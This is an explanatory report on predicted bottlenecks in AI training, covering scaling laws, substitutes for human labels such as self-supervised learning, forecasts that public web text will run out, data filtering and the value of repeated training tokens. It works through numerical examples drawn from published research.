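# Predicted bottlenecks in AI training: which were replaced by substitutes and which remain

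## What counts as a training bottleneck, and how one input replaces another

A training bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits progress in AI at a given time, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. Modern AI systems learn mostly from examples and practice rather than hand-written rules, so they need a supply of examples, people who can tell right answers from wrong ones, and very large amounts of computing power. Since about 2012, when neural networks trained on large datasets took over the field, researchers have predicted shortages, first of labelled pictures and later of human-written text, expert feedback and computing power. Some of these shortages ended when developers found a substitute, while others changed or still remain.

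### Inputs and stages

A language model is a program that predicts text. It processes and produces text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers set during training. At each training step, the model makes predictions, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the same error less likely next time.

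Training a model takes five inputs: data, labels, human feedback, computing power and evaluation. Data is the raw material, such as web pages, books, code and pictures. A label is a correct answer that a person attaches to one item of data, such as the word "cat" on a photograph. Human feedback is a person's judgment of the model's own output, such as which of two answers is better. Computing power, or compute, is the arithmetic that the chips perform. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model twice as large trained on twice as much text takes four times as much compute. Evaluation, the easiest input to overlook, means testing which models are better. Without it, developers cannot choose between two datasets or notice that a change did harm. Somebody has to write the tests and know the answers.

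Most leading developers keep the details of their training private, but some open projects document every stage. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the compute. The model learns to predict the next token of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This requires no human labeling because the next word of the text is the right answer. The largest model's pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning a model wrote or rewrote them. A middle stage continues next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and worked reasoning.

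The model then practises in post-training, working with a search engine, a sandboxed computer or a simulated user. A verifier scores the outcome, and training favours whatever succeeded. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions this way, merged them into one model, and finished by training it on demonstrations aimed at its remaining weaknesses. The team ran evaluations throughout and used the results to change what went into later stages.

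Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, followed a similar sequence with a 32-billion-parameter model and also used preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. They reported that pretraining and the middle stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 chips and post-training about 9 days, for a total cost of $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining needs large amounts of text and compute but little work from any individual person. Post-training is shorter, but it needs a supply of tasks, answers and judgments.

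### Bottlenecks and substitutes

Whether a scarce input becomes a bottleneck depends on how well other inputs can replace it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains this using complements, which are inputs that are of little use without each other. In one example, two computing processes are both necessary, and their costs add up. If they cost the same at the start and researchers make one of them free, the total cost falls by half. Further work on that process can't reduce the total any more, because all the remaining cost comes from the other process. The paper lists research labour, data and several uses of compute as inputs that could become bottlenecks in this way.

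Substitution means getting the same training result with less of a scarce input by using more of another. Economists measure how easy this is with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If it is 0, they work only in fixed proportions.

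The elasticity of substitution is hard to estimate for AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for research staff and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies bought far more compute per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58, well into the range of substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models, instead of raw compute, the estimate dropped to about zero. The same 27 yearly observations, several of them partly guesswork, therefore make staff and compute look like either substitutes or complements, depending on how the compute input is measured. Whether data is scarce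 also depends on what is counted as data.

A predicted shortage can end in three ways, and each leaves traces in what developers buy.

- It dissolved if the input stopped limiting progress. Developers then spend less on it, at least as a share of their budgets, while models go on improving.
- It moved if the shortage reappeared in another input, usually a more skilled one. Spending on the old input falls and spending on the new one climbs: a company stops paying crowd workers to tag photographs, for instance, and starts paying physicians to write exam questions.
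- It persisted if the input still limits progress. Spending on it rises from one generation of models to the next, and developers who lack it cannot make up the difference with something else.

Spending alone can mislead, because a company may buy more of an input when its price collapses or when it becomes useful for a new purpose, and neither means the input is scarce. Experiments can provide a second test. They can take away part of an input, hold everything else fixed, and measure how much of the other inputs it takes to recover the loss. This test matters more because the spending data are poor. Cunningham and colleagues count the division of research budgets between people, data and compute among the biggest unknowns in the field. They cite an estimate that around a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries, but they found no figures for the compute that AI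 systems use when they help with research.

### How far compute can replace data

The best-studied exchange is between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from these two quantities. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this one:

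L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token. The loss is logarithmic, so a loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 14 percent. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited training text. A and B set the scale of the penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by 21 percent, and doubling the text cuts the data penalty by 18 percent.

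Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.0835 and its data penalty 0.163, so its predicted loss is about 1.94. If the text is halved, the data penalty rises by 0.035, to 0.198, and the size penalty has to fall by the same amount, to 0.0485, to keep the loss unchanged. That takes 4.9 times the parameters, or about 345 billion. Training then requires about two and a half times as much compute, which a developer short of text might well accept.

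Halving the text again, to a quarter of the original, raises the data penalty to 0.077 above its starting point. To match the original loss, the size penalty must fall to about 0.006, which requires about 2,200 times the original parameters, or about 153 trillion, and roughly 550 times the compute. Below about 320 billion tokens, 23 percent of the original text, the data penalty alone exceeds the original sum of the two penalties, so no model of any size can reach the original loss.

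The exact figures are unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got different constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They traced the discrepancy to the original fitting procedure, which had stopped too early, and to rounding in the original paper, including of a data exponent that was 0.2849 before rounding. The rounding makes a large difference at the extreme end of the example. The table gives the number of parameters needed to match the original 70-billion-parameter model under each set of constants.

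| Training text | Published constants, rounded | Published constants, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 70 billion | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| One half | 345 billion | 270 billion | 170 billion |
| One quarter | 153 trillion | 9 trillion | 1 trillion |
| One eighth | impossible | impossible | impossible |

So rounding produced the "over 100 trillion" figure but does not explain the shape of the curve. In every column, the first halving is easy, the second is hard and the third is infeasible. The refit also agrees with the practical rule drawn from the original work, about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that this rule holds even when the original models' parameters are counted in ways that differ by up to 15 percent.

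A more basic worry is that the formula adds the two penalties as if they were independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) measured how they interact and found that the additive formula errs most, by several percent of the loss, where model size and data are furthest out of balance. In the worked example, 3 percent of the 1.94 loss would be 0.06, which is most of the size penalty. The paper's own formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power before adding E, and it predicts better. In both formulas, as the model grows without limit, the loss approaches a floor that depends only on the amount of text. The exact level of that floor is uncertain.

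Both describe a given way of training, though, and a better method can change the limit. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With the usual recipe, which repeats the text and enlarges the model, extra compute soon made results worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because it had begun to memorise its training text. Weight decay, which keeps parameters small, fixed this when set to up to 30 times its usual strength. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards a floor of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the floor to 3.34, and tuning lowered it to 3.27. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of these methods.

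That is a large substitution of compute for data, although even the improved recipe levels off. The experiment used only about 1/75,000 of the text that went into the largest K2-Horizon model. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that the gain persists with more text, but the factor of five is not settled at full scale.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

The D in the formula measures only the number of tokens. A trillion tokens of advertising copy and a trillion tokens of textbooks give the same D, and a developer can have plenty of text but still lack the kind it needs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow a runaway acceleration of AI research but not stop it. The essay uses a more helpful division, which it credits to Herbie Bradley.

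A developer has a shortage of quantity when it needs more material of a kind it already has, such as more articles like those in Wikipedia. Forecasts of text running out are about this kind of shortage, and larger models and better recipes can partly make up for it. For example, Kim and colleagues found that four billion tokens of mathematical web text, used with their methods, improved a model more than 73 billion tokens of the same dataset used in the ordinary way.

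A shortage of quality is a lack of better examples of the same skills. For example, a developer may have many solutions to hard mathematics problems that skip steps or contain errors, but lack careful step-by-step solutions by experts. Filtering helps by removing the worst material, but it leaves less data. Quality also changes how the other inputs trade off against each other. Besiroglu and colleagues point to work by the developers of the DeepSeek models, who found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower with better data.

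Data lack coverage when they do not show a skill at all. Forethought gives the example of financial modelling in Excel, where a company may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no step-by-step record of how an analyst made one. Repeating or filtering the finished spreadsheets will not fill that gap. Someone who knows the work has to record it, or build a setting in which a model can practise it and get a reliable score.

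## Labelled examples and self-supervised learning

For most of the 2010s, labelled examples seemed to be the training input most likely to run short. The standard method was supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples that people have marked with the right answer. Each new skill seemed to need its own set of labelled examples, and harder skills seemed to need more.

### Why labels looked scarce

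ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, shows how much work labelling took. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) aimed for an average of 500 to 1,000 clean pictures for most of the 80,000 categories in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The team started with undergraduates. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) later gave the calculation. Having three people check each of 10,000 candidate pictures for 40,000 categories, at two pictures a second, would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break. The team also considered using algorithms for part of the job, but a dataset made by machine could be no better than the best algorithms of the time. They eventually used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the pictures between 2007 and 2010.

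The workers voted on whether a picture showed the category. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it might take five voters to confirm that a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer to confirm that it showed a cat. The team therefore first collected at least ten votes on a sample of pictures from each category to find out how much agreement that category required. An independent check found 99.7 percent of the labels correct. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories. A yearly contest used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.28 million training pictures. The winner's five best guesses were all wrong for 28 percent of test pictures in 2010 and for 3 percent in 2016.

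Naming the object in a picture is also the kind of labelling that takes the least work. The ImageNet team needed one worker to draw a box around an object, another to check the box and a third to look for objects without boxes. Marking the presence or absence of 200 kinds of object in 400,000 pictures would have taken 80 million answers, so the team asked about groups first ("is there an animal?") and, if the answer was no, skipped the questions about each kind in the group. Workers outlined more than 2.5 million individual objects for *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a dataset of everyday scenes.

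Drawing on this experience, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) suggested in their textbook *Deep Learning* that a supervised model would generally perform acceptably with about 5,000 labelled examples per category, and would match or exceed people with at least 10 million in total. By this rule of thumb, acceptable performance on all of ImageNet's categories would take 109 million labels, nearly eight times as many as the dataset had.

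In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) measured how much more labelled data improves performance. They trained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million pictures from a Google collection, then adapted them to tasks such as finding objects in a scene. Performance grew with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase brought roughly the same gain. On one object-finding test, going from ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures to 300 million raised the score from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100. If people did the labelling at the rate Li and Deng assumed, one tenfold increase would turn 19 years of work into 190, and a second would turn it into 1,900.

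But an algorithm, rather than people, had labelled those 300 million pictures. It guessed the labels from web pages and user behaviour, and about 20 percent of them were wrong. The extra pictures still helped. Google's researchers continued this approach in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), which used nearly three billion pictures labelled by a semi-automatic process. So the 2017 result made human labelling look hopeless at scale, but it also showed that careful human labels might not be necessary. Sun and colleagues saw a bright future for training without labels, although they judged most such methods of the time exploratory and far behind supervised learning.

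### Rules in place of hand labels

One early workaround kept supervised learning but reduced the effort of labelling. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) described labelling as increasingly the largest bottleneck in deploying machine learning, especially for material such as medical images that only trained experts can label. Their system lets experts write short labelling rules instead of marking examples one by one.

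Suppose the task is to find statements in medical papers that a chemical causes a disease. One rule looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It labels the statement "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease comes first, and gives no label if the word is missing. Another rule looks the pair up in a database of known chemical effects. Such rules contradict each other, and some are inaccurate. Snorkel estimates the accuracy of each rule without any correct labels, using only how often the rules agree.

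A simple case shows why that is possible. Suppose three rules always answer, do better than guessing and make their mistakes independently. If a rule is right with probability p, define its edge as 2p − 1, so a coin flip has an edge of 0 and a perfect rule has an edge of 1. For any two rules, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their edges. If rules A and B agree on 74 percent of examples, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't gives 0.64, the square of A's edge. A's edge is therefore 0.8, and A is right 90 percent of the time. The same steps give 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C. Snorkel's model is more general and also handles rules that tend to make the same mistakes.

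Snorkel then combines the rules' outputs into a probability for each example, and an ordinary neural network trains on those probabilities. The network can pick up patterns that the rules don't cover. On average, the results came within 3.60 percent of those from models trained on large hand-labelled sets. In a user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel, and the models performed 45.5 percent better on average than models built from seven hours of hand labelling. Users still needed small hand-labelled sets for development and testing, and every new task needed someone who knew the subject well enough to write the rules.

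### Taking the label from the data

Self-supervised learning needs no annotators at this stage of training. A program hides part of the data and the model predicts the hidden part, which serves as the label.

Next-word prediction is the simplest version of self-supervised learning. Take the sentence "Ice melts in warm water". The model receives "Ice" and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The next word is "melts", so the penalty depends on the probability the model gave that word. The program then moves one word along and repeats. The probabilities below are invented, and real models work with tokens instead of whole words.

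| Text the model sees | Actual next word | Probability the model gave it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | melts | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Ice melts | in | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Ice melts in | warm | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Ice melts in warm | water | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Each penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss is their average:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(actual word | words before it)

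T is the number of predictions, here four, and Σ means a sum over all of them. The loss is 1.80, and it is the same L that scaling laws predict. If training raises the probability of "water" from 0.50 to 0.60, its penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.51. Preferring "water" to "cement" requires some grammar and some knowledge of ice, so a model that keeps lowering its loss on varied text has to learn a good deal about both language and the world.

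A five-word sentence thus provides four labelled examples without anyone having to label them. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which gave it about a million times as many labels as ImageNet has pictures.

BERT, a language model that Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018, learns by filling gaps in text. A program hides about 15 percent of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides, as in "Ice ___ in warm water". The penalty is the same, but averaged over only the hidden tokens. Seeing both sides helps the model classify finished texts. However, each pass yields labels for only about one token in seven, and filling gaps prepares the model poorly for writing.

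Pictures are harder because they have no vocabulary to choose from. SimCLR, the method in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), avoids predicting pixels. A program makes two altered copies of every picture by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. A network turns each copy into a vector, a list of numbers. It then has to pick out, from all the other copies in the batch, the one that came from the same original. With N pictures there are 2N copies, so each copy has one correct partner and 2(N − 1) wrong ones. *Enhancing Self-Supervised Learning for Remote Sensing with Elevation Data* (2023) sets out the loss, which for copy i and its partner j is:

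loss(i, j) = −ln [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum runs over every copy k except i itself. The temperature τ controls how heavily the loss penalises high similarity to the wrong copies. Two pictures give four copies. If one copy has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.1 and 0.2 to the other two, and τ is 0.5, the fraction is 4.95 / (4.95 + 1.22 + 1.49), or 0.65, and the loss is 0.44. As in next-word prediction, the model assigns a probability to each option and the data determines which one is right. A person still chooses the alterations, and that choice builds in an assumption. For example, distorting colours trains the network to ignore colour, which is a mistake if the task is to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

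Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a model to match pictures with captions instead. They collected 400 million pictures with text from the internet, using 500,000 search terms and keeping at most 20,000 pairs per term so that common subjects would not dominate. The model, CLIP, has one network for pictures and another for text. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs, so each picture had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Training raised the cosine similarity of the right matches and lowered that of the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was far less efficient because people can describe the same picture in many ways.

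CLIP can then classify pictures without further training. The user writes out the category names, the text network turns them into vectors, and the model selects the name whose vector is closest to the picture's. Whether CLIP's training counts as self-supervised is debatable, since people wrote the captions, but they wrote them for their own purposes and no developer had to pay for them as labels.

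### How many labels this saved

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, measured how far pretraining could reduce the need for labelled examples. Their method, ULMFiT, first trained a model to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia. The model then continued training on text from the target task and finally learned the task itself from labelled examples. The main test was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. With 100 labelled reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a model trained from scratch on 1,000. When it also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones, so Wikipedia and the unlabelled reviews had replaced about 9,900 labels.

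GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented in 2020, skipped the last training step. The user puts a few solved examples and an unsolved one into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The model then continues the pattern without changing its parameters. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A large BERT model trained on the full labelled sets scored 69.0, but the best specialised system scored 89.0. In 2020, then, a few dozen examples could replace thousands if middling results were good enough, but labelled data still greatly improved the best results.

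Vision followed a similar course. *The NT-Xent loss upper bound* (2022) notes that SimCLR beat AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet contest winner, with a hundredth of the labels. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of self-supervision, because network designs had improved a lot in the eight years between them. CLIP classified 76.2 percent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly without using any of the 1.28 million training labels, matching ResNet-50, a supervised network from 2015. An earlier attempt to classify ImageNet pictures from language alone had reached 11.5 percent.

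CLIP's match with ResNet-50 is a weaker result than it may appear, because the best system of the time scored 88.4 percent and CLIP had over 300 times as many pictures as ResNet-50. A textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), also cautions that such comparisons between whole systems do not isolate a single cause. This matters less for the question of labels, because a developer wants to know whether some affordable combination of other inputs can replace them, and 400 million captions could.

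More recent vision models also do without captions. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters on pictures alone, including 1.689 billion from public Instagram posts. A "student" network is given some crops of a picture and learns to produce the same output as a "teacher" network given different crops. The teacher is a running average of the student's past parameters, so it needs no labels. The student also fills in hidden patches, much as BERT fills in words.

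Siméoni and colleagues froze the network and trained only a single layer on top of it to classify ImageNet pictures. It scored 88.4 percent. The best caption-trained model scored 89.3, and the best supervised model, trained on three to four billion labelled pictures, scored 89.5 under a slightly different procedure. DINOv3 was well ahead of the caption-trained models on tasks that depend on fine detail. When a single added layer had to assign every pixel in a scene to a category, DINOv3 scored 55.9 and the best caption-trained model scored 42.7. That gap makes sense, because captions contain little information about where things are in a picture.

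### What people still have to label

A shortage of labels no longer limits general training. Language and vision models now learn most of what they know without anyone labelling examples for them, and they kept improving after developers stopped paying for labels in proportion to the size of the training set. Developers still need labels, though fewer, and more skilled people now do some of the labelling.

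Some of these labels specify the task. A network trained on unlabelled pictures may group dogs by breed, posture or background, and nothing in the pictures determines which grouping a user wants. CLIP needs the category names, and GPT-3 needs a handful of examples. DINOv3's 88.4 percent required all of ImageNet's training labels for that one added layer, and its object detector learned from large sets of hand-drawn boxes. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) calls human annotations "indispensable" in its subtitle. They are indispensable for specifying what a system should do, although far fewer are needed now.

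Human-made datasets also guided the choice of DINOv3's training pictures. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion Instagram pictures and automatically picked a balanced selection. They then added pictures resembling those in existing research datasets, along with some of the datasets themselves. In shorter trial runs, a model trained on the unselected pool scored 70.1 percent at recognising plant and animal species, and one trained on the final mixture scored 87.0 percent, so the pool lacked coverage despite its size.

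Testing also requires labels, and they need to be more accurate as models improve. ImageNet's organisers labelled 150,000 pictures separately for validation and testing, and Radford and colleagues used more than 30 existing datasets to test CLIP. DINOv3 trailed the two best caption-trained models by 0.7 to 0.9 points on ImageNet's original validation labels, but the three were within 0.1 points of each other on a corrected version. At that level of accuracy, labelling errors can be as large as the differences between models. Crowd workers can tell whether a picture shows a cat, but fewer people can provide correct answers to harder questions.

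Fields with little raw data gained less from self-supervision. Howard and Ruder's figures give some idea of how much less. Pretraining on Wikipedia alone cut the labels needed by a factor of ten, and the factor of 100 depended on having 50,000 unlabelled reviews of the right kind. A hospital with a few hundred scans of a rare disease has no comparable collection. General models can help, and *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for medical ultrasound, includes DINOv3 in its comparison. But the benchmark still adapts each model to the medical tasks by probing and fine-tuning, which require labelled scans and someone qualified to label them.

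Developers also began using human feedback as a new kind of label for language models that answer questions. Because next-word prediction improves with more text, developers who no longer had to buy labels came to depend on the supply of human writing.

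## Human-written text: forecasts of exhaustion, filtering and repetition

The public web grows by a few percent a year, while the training sets of language models have more than doubled every year. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tried to calculate when a single model would train on all the usable public text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024.

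That forecast failed. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the estimated stock, and training sets kept growing. In a revised version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised the estimate to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected training sets to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

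### How the estimate works

The 2024 version starts from the number of web pages that search engines have indexed:

stock = pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte × (1 + g)^t

Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a proxy for the size of the web and estimated that the index holds 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the total is about 440 trillion tokens. Each of these figures is uncertain, and a simulation that allowed for this gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

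Filtering experiments suggested that 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is worth training on. Other experiments suggested that training on the same text several times is worth two to five times as much as training on it once. At the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, filtering reduces 510 trillion tokens to about 100 trillion, and repetition raises that to the equivalent of about 320 trillion. The headline figure of 300 trillion therefore represents roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens, each counted about three times.

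Villalobos and colleagues estimated future demand for text by averaging two projections. The first extends the historical trend, in which the largest training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The second is based on how much compute developers will be able to afford, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The two projections stay close until about 2030.

The historical trend alone is enough to show which assumptions matter. The table changes one at a time.

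| Assumption | Years after 2024 until one model uses the whole stock |
|---|---|
| Stock of 300 trillion tokens, demand growing 2.4 times a year | 3.9 |
| Stock of 100 trillion | 2.6 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion | 5.3 |
| Demand growing 1.86 times a year | 5.5 |
| Demand growing 3 times a year | 3.1 |
| Models overtrained 5 times | 3.0 |
| Models overtrained 100 times | 1.3 |

Because demand grows exponentially, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text moves the projected exhaustion date by less than three years. The growth rate of demand affects the date at least as much and is hard to predict. Epoch AI's tracking of language datasets gives a faster rate of 3.7 times a year, which would bring the date forward to 2026.

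Overtraining means giving a small model more text than the 20-token rule recommends. Developers do this because small models are cheaper to run. Training at 5 times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters uses about 2.2 (√5) times as much text for the same compute. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was overtrained by a factor of 10.

Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

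### What developers have disclosed

Epoch's trend projects a training set of about 58 trillion tokens for 2026. The largest disclosed figure compared here is 33 trillion, for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 20 trillion, *Motif 3* (2026) 12.5 trillion and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) 8.2 trillion. For 2025, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 11.2 trillion for SmolLM3 and about 6 trillion for the smaller Olmo 3 model. From Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4, the largest disclosed figure grew by about 50% a year, much more slowly than Epoch projected.

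This slowdown is weak evidence of a text shortage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in the growth of pretraining runs to a lack of chips and to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. The comparison also omits the strongest commercial models, because their developers keep such details private. Villalobos and colleagues had to infer the figure of about 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from estimates of compute.

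Token counts also don't show how much of the text people wrote or how often it was repeated in training. The largest category in Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data, about half of the first 15 trillion tokens, combines filtered web pages with synthetic versions of them. About 70 percent of Motif 3's training text came from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection, so separate developers are partly training on the same text. Developers also split text into tokens differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under other developers' methods.

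Taken at face value, 33 trillion is about a third of the 100 trillion distinct tokens in Epoch's estimate. Yet *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) opens by stating that developers have exhausted the high-quality public collections used for the most advanced models. The estimate and this statement can both be right, because how much text counts as high-quality depends on how strict the filter is.

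### Filtering raw web text

Before 2023, many developers assumed that books, scientific papers and encyclopedias made better training text than web pages. Penedo and colleagues tested this with RefinedWeb, a dataset made entirely from Common Crawl. Their pipeline worked in this order:

1. It dropped addresses on a blocklist, extracted the main text of each page and identified the language.
2. It removed pages that repeated themselves or looked like spam, and deleted stray lines such as menu items.
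3. It removed near-copies of whole documents, then long passages that appeared word for word elsewhere.

Filtering removed nearly 90 percent of the documents, many of them because they were not in English. About 5 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them outperformed models trained on curated collections. This result led Epoch to multiply its estimate of high-quality text by five.

Later pipelines added a step that scores each page for quality. In 2024, the FineWeb team at Hugging Face applied similar cleaning to 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and kept 15 trillion tokens. The team then had a language model rate nearly half a million pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, and trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 produced FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens. Small models trained on it scored 37 percent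 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 33 percent for models trained on FineWeb without this filter. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 percent.

DataComp-LM, also from 2024, made filters easier to compare by fixing a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and standard training recipes, so that only the choice of text varied. The best filter was a simple classifier that kept the 10 percent of pages most like good answers to instructions and popular explanations on Reddit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the filtered text scored 64 percent on MMLU, 6.6 points above the previous best model with open training data, and used 40 percent less compute. The paper also found that filters that agreed more closely with human raters did not reliably produce better training sets, so careful human reading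 of web pages would probably not have improved on the classifier.

But the strictly filtered datasets are small. A 33-trillion-token training run on FineWeb-Edu alone would have to go through the dataset 25 times. The benefit of strict filtering therefore depends on how well models learn from text they have already seen.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out. They assumed that each repeat of a text teaches the model a fixed fraction of what the previous pass taught. Adding up the passes gives, to a close approximation:

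D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats, one less than the number of passes. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect, and it replaces D in the scaling law. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. Its fitted value was 15.39, so each repeat is worth about 6 percent less than the one before.

If a developer trains on 1 trillion distinct tokens for four passes, three of the passes are repeats, so D′ = 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−0.195)) = 3.73 trillion. The model learns as much from these 4 trillion tokens as it would from 3.73 trillion fresh ones, so a repeated token is worth 91 percent of a fresh one on average. With 40 passes, the model trains on 40 trillion tokens, but D′ is only 15.2 trillion. The average repeated token is then worth 36 percent of a fresh one, and the fortieth pass adds only 8 percent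 as much as fresh text would. D′ never exceeds 16.4 trillion, however many passes the developer adds.

The four-pass result has good direct support. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four passes finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens for a single pass. The 40-pass result is much less reliable, because extra passes can become useless in the formula but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded outlying runs in which more training made the model worse, and they noted that the formula badly underestimates the loss of failing models, such as some trained for 44 passes.

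Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided the problem by comparing repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check this way ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which the 2023 formula rules out. A second pass was still worth 87 to 102 percent of fresh text. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after this many passes:

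passes ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives about 5.5 passes, and at 300 it gives about 10.6. The 2023 formula puts the same point at about 25 passes for every model. Chai and Xiong's main experiment used models of at most 361 million parameters and a single training recipe, so the exact numbers may not hold for large models.

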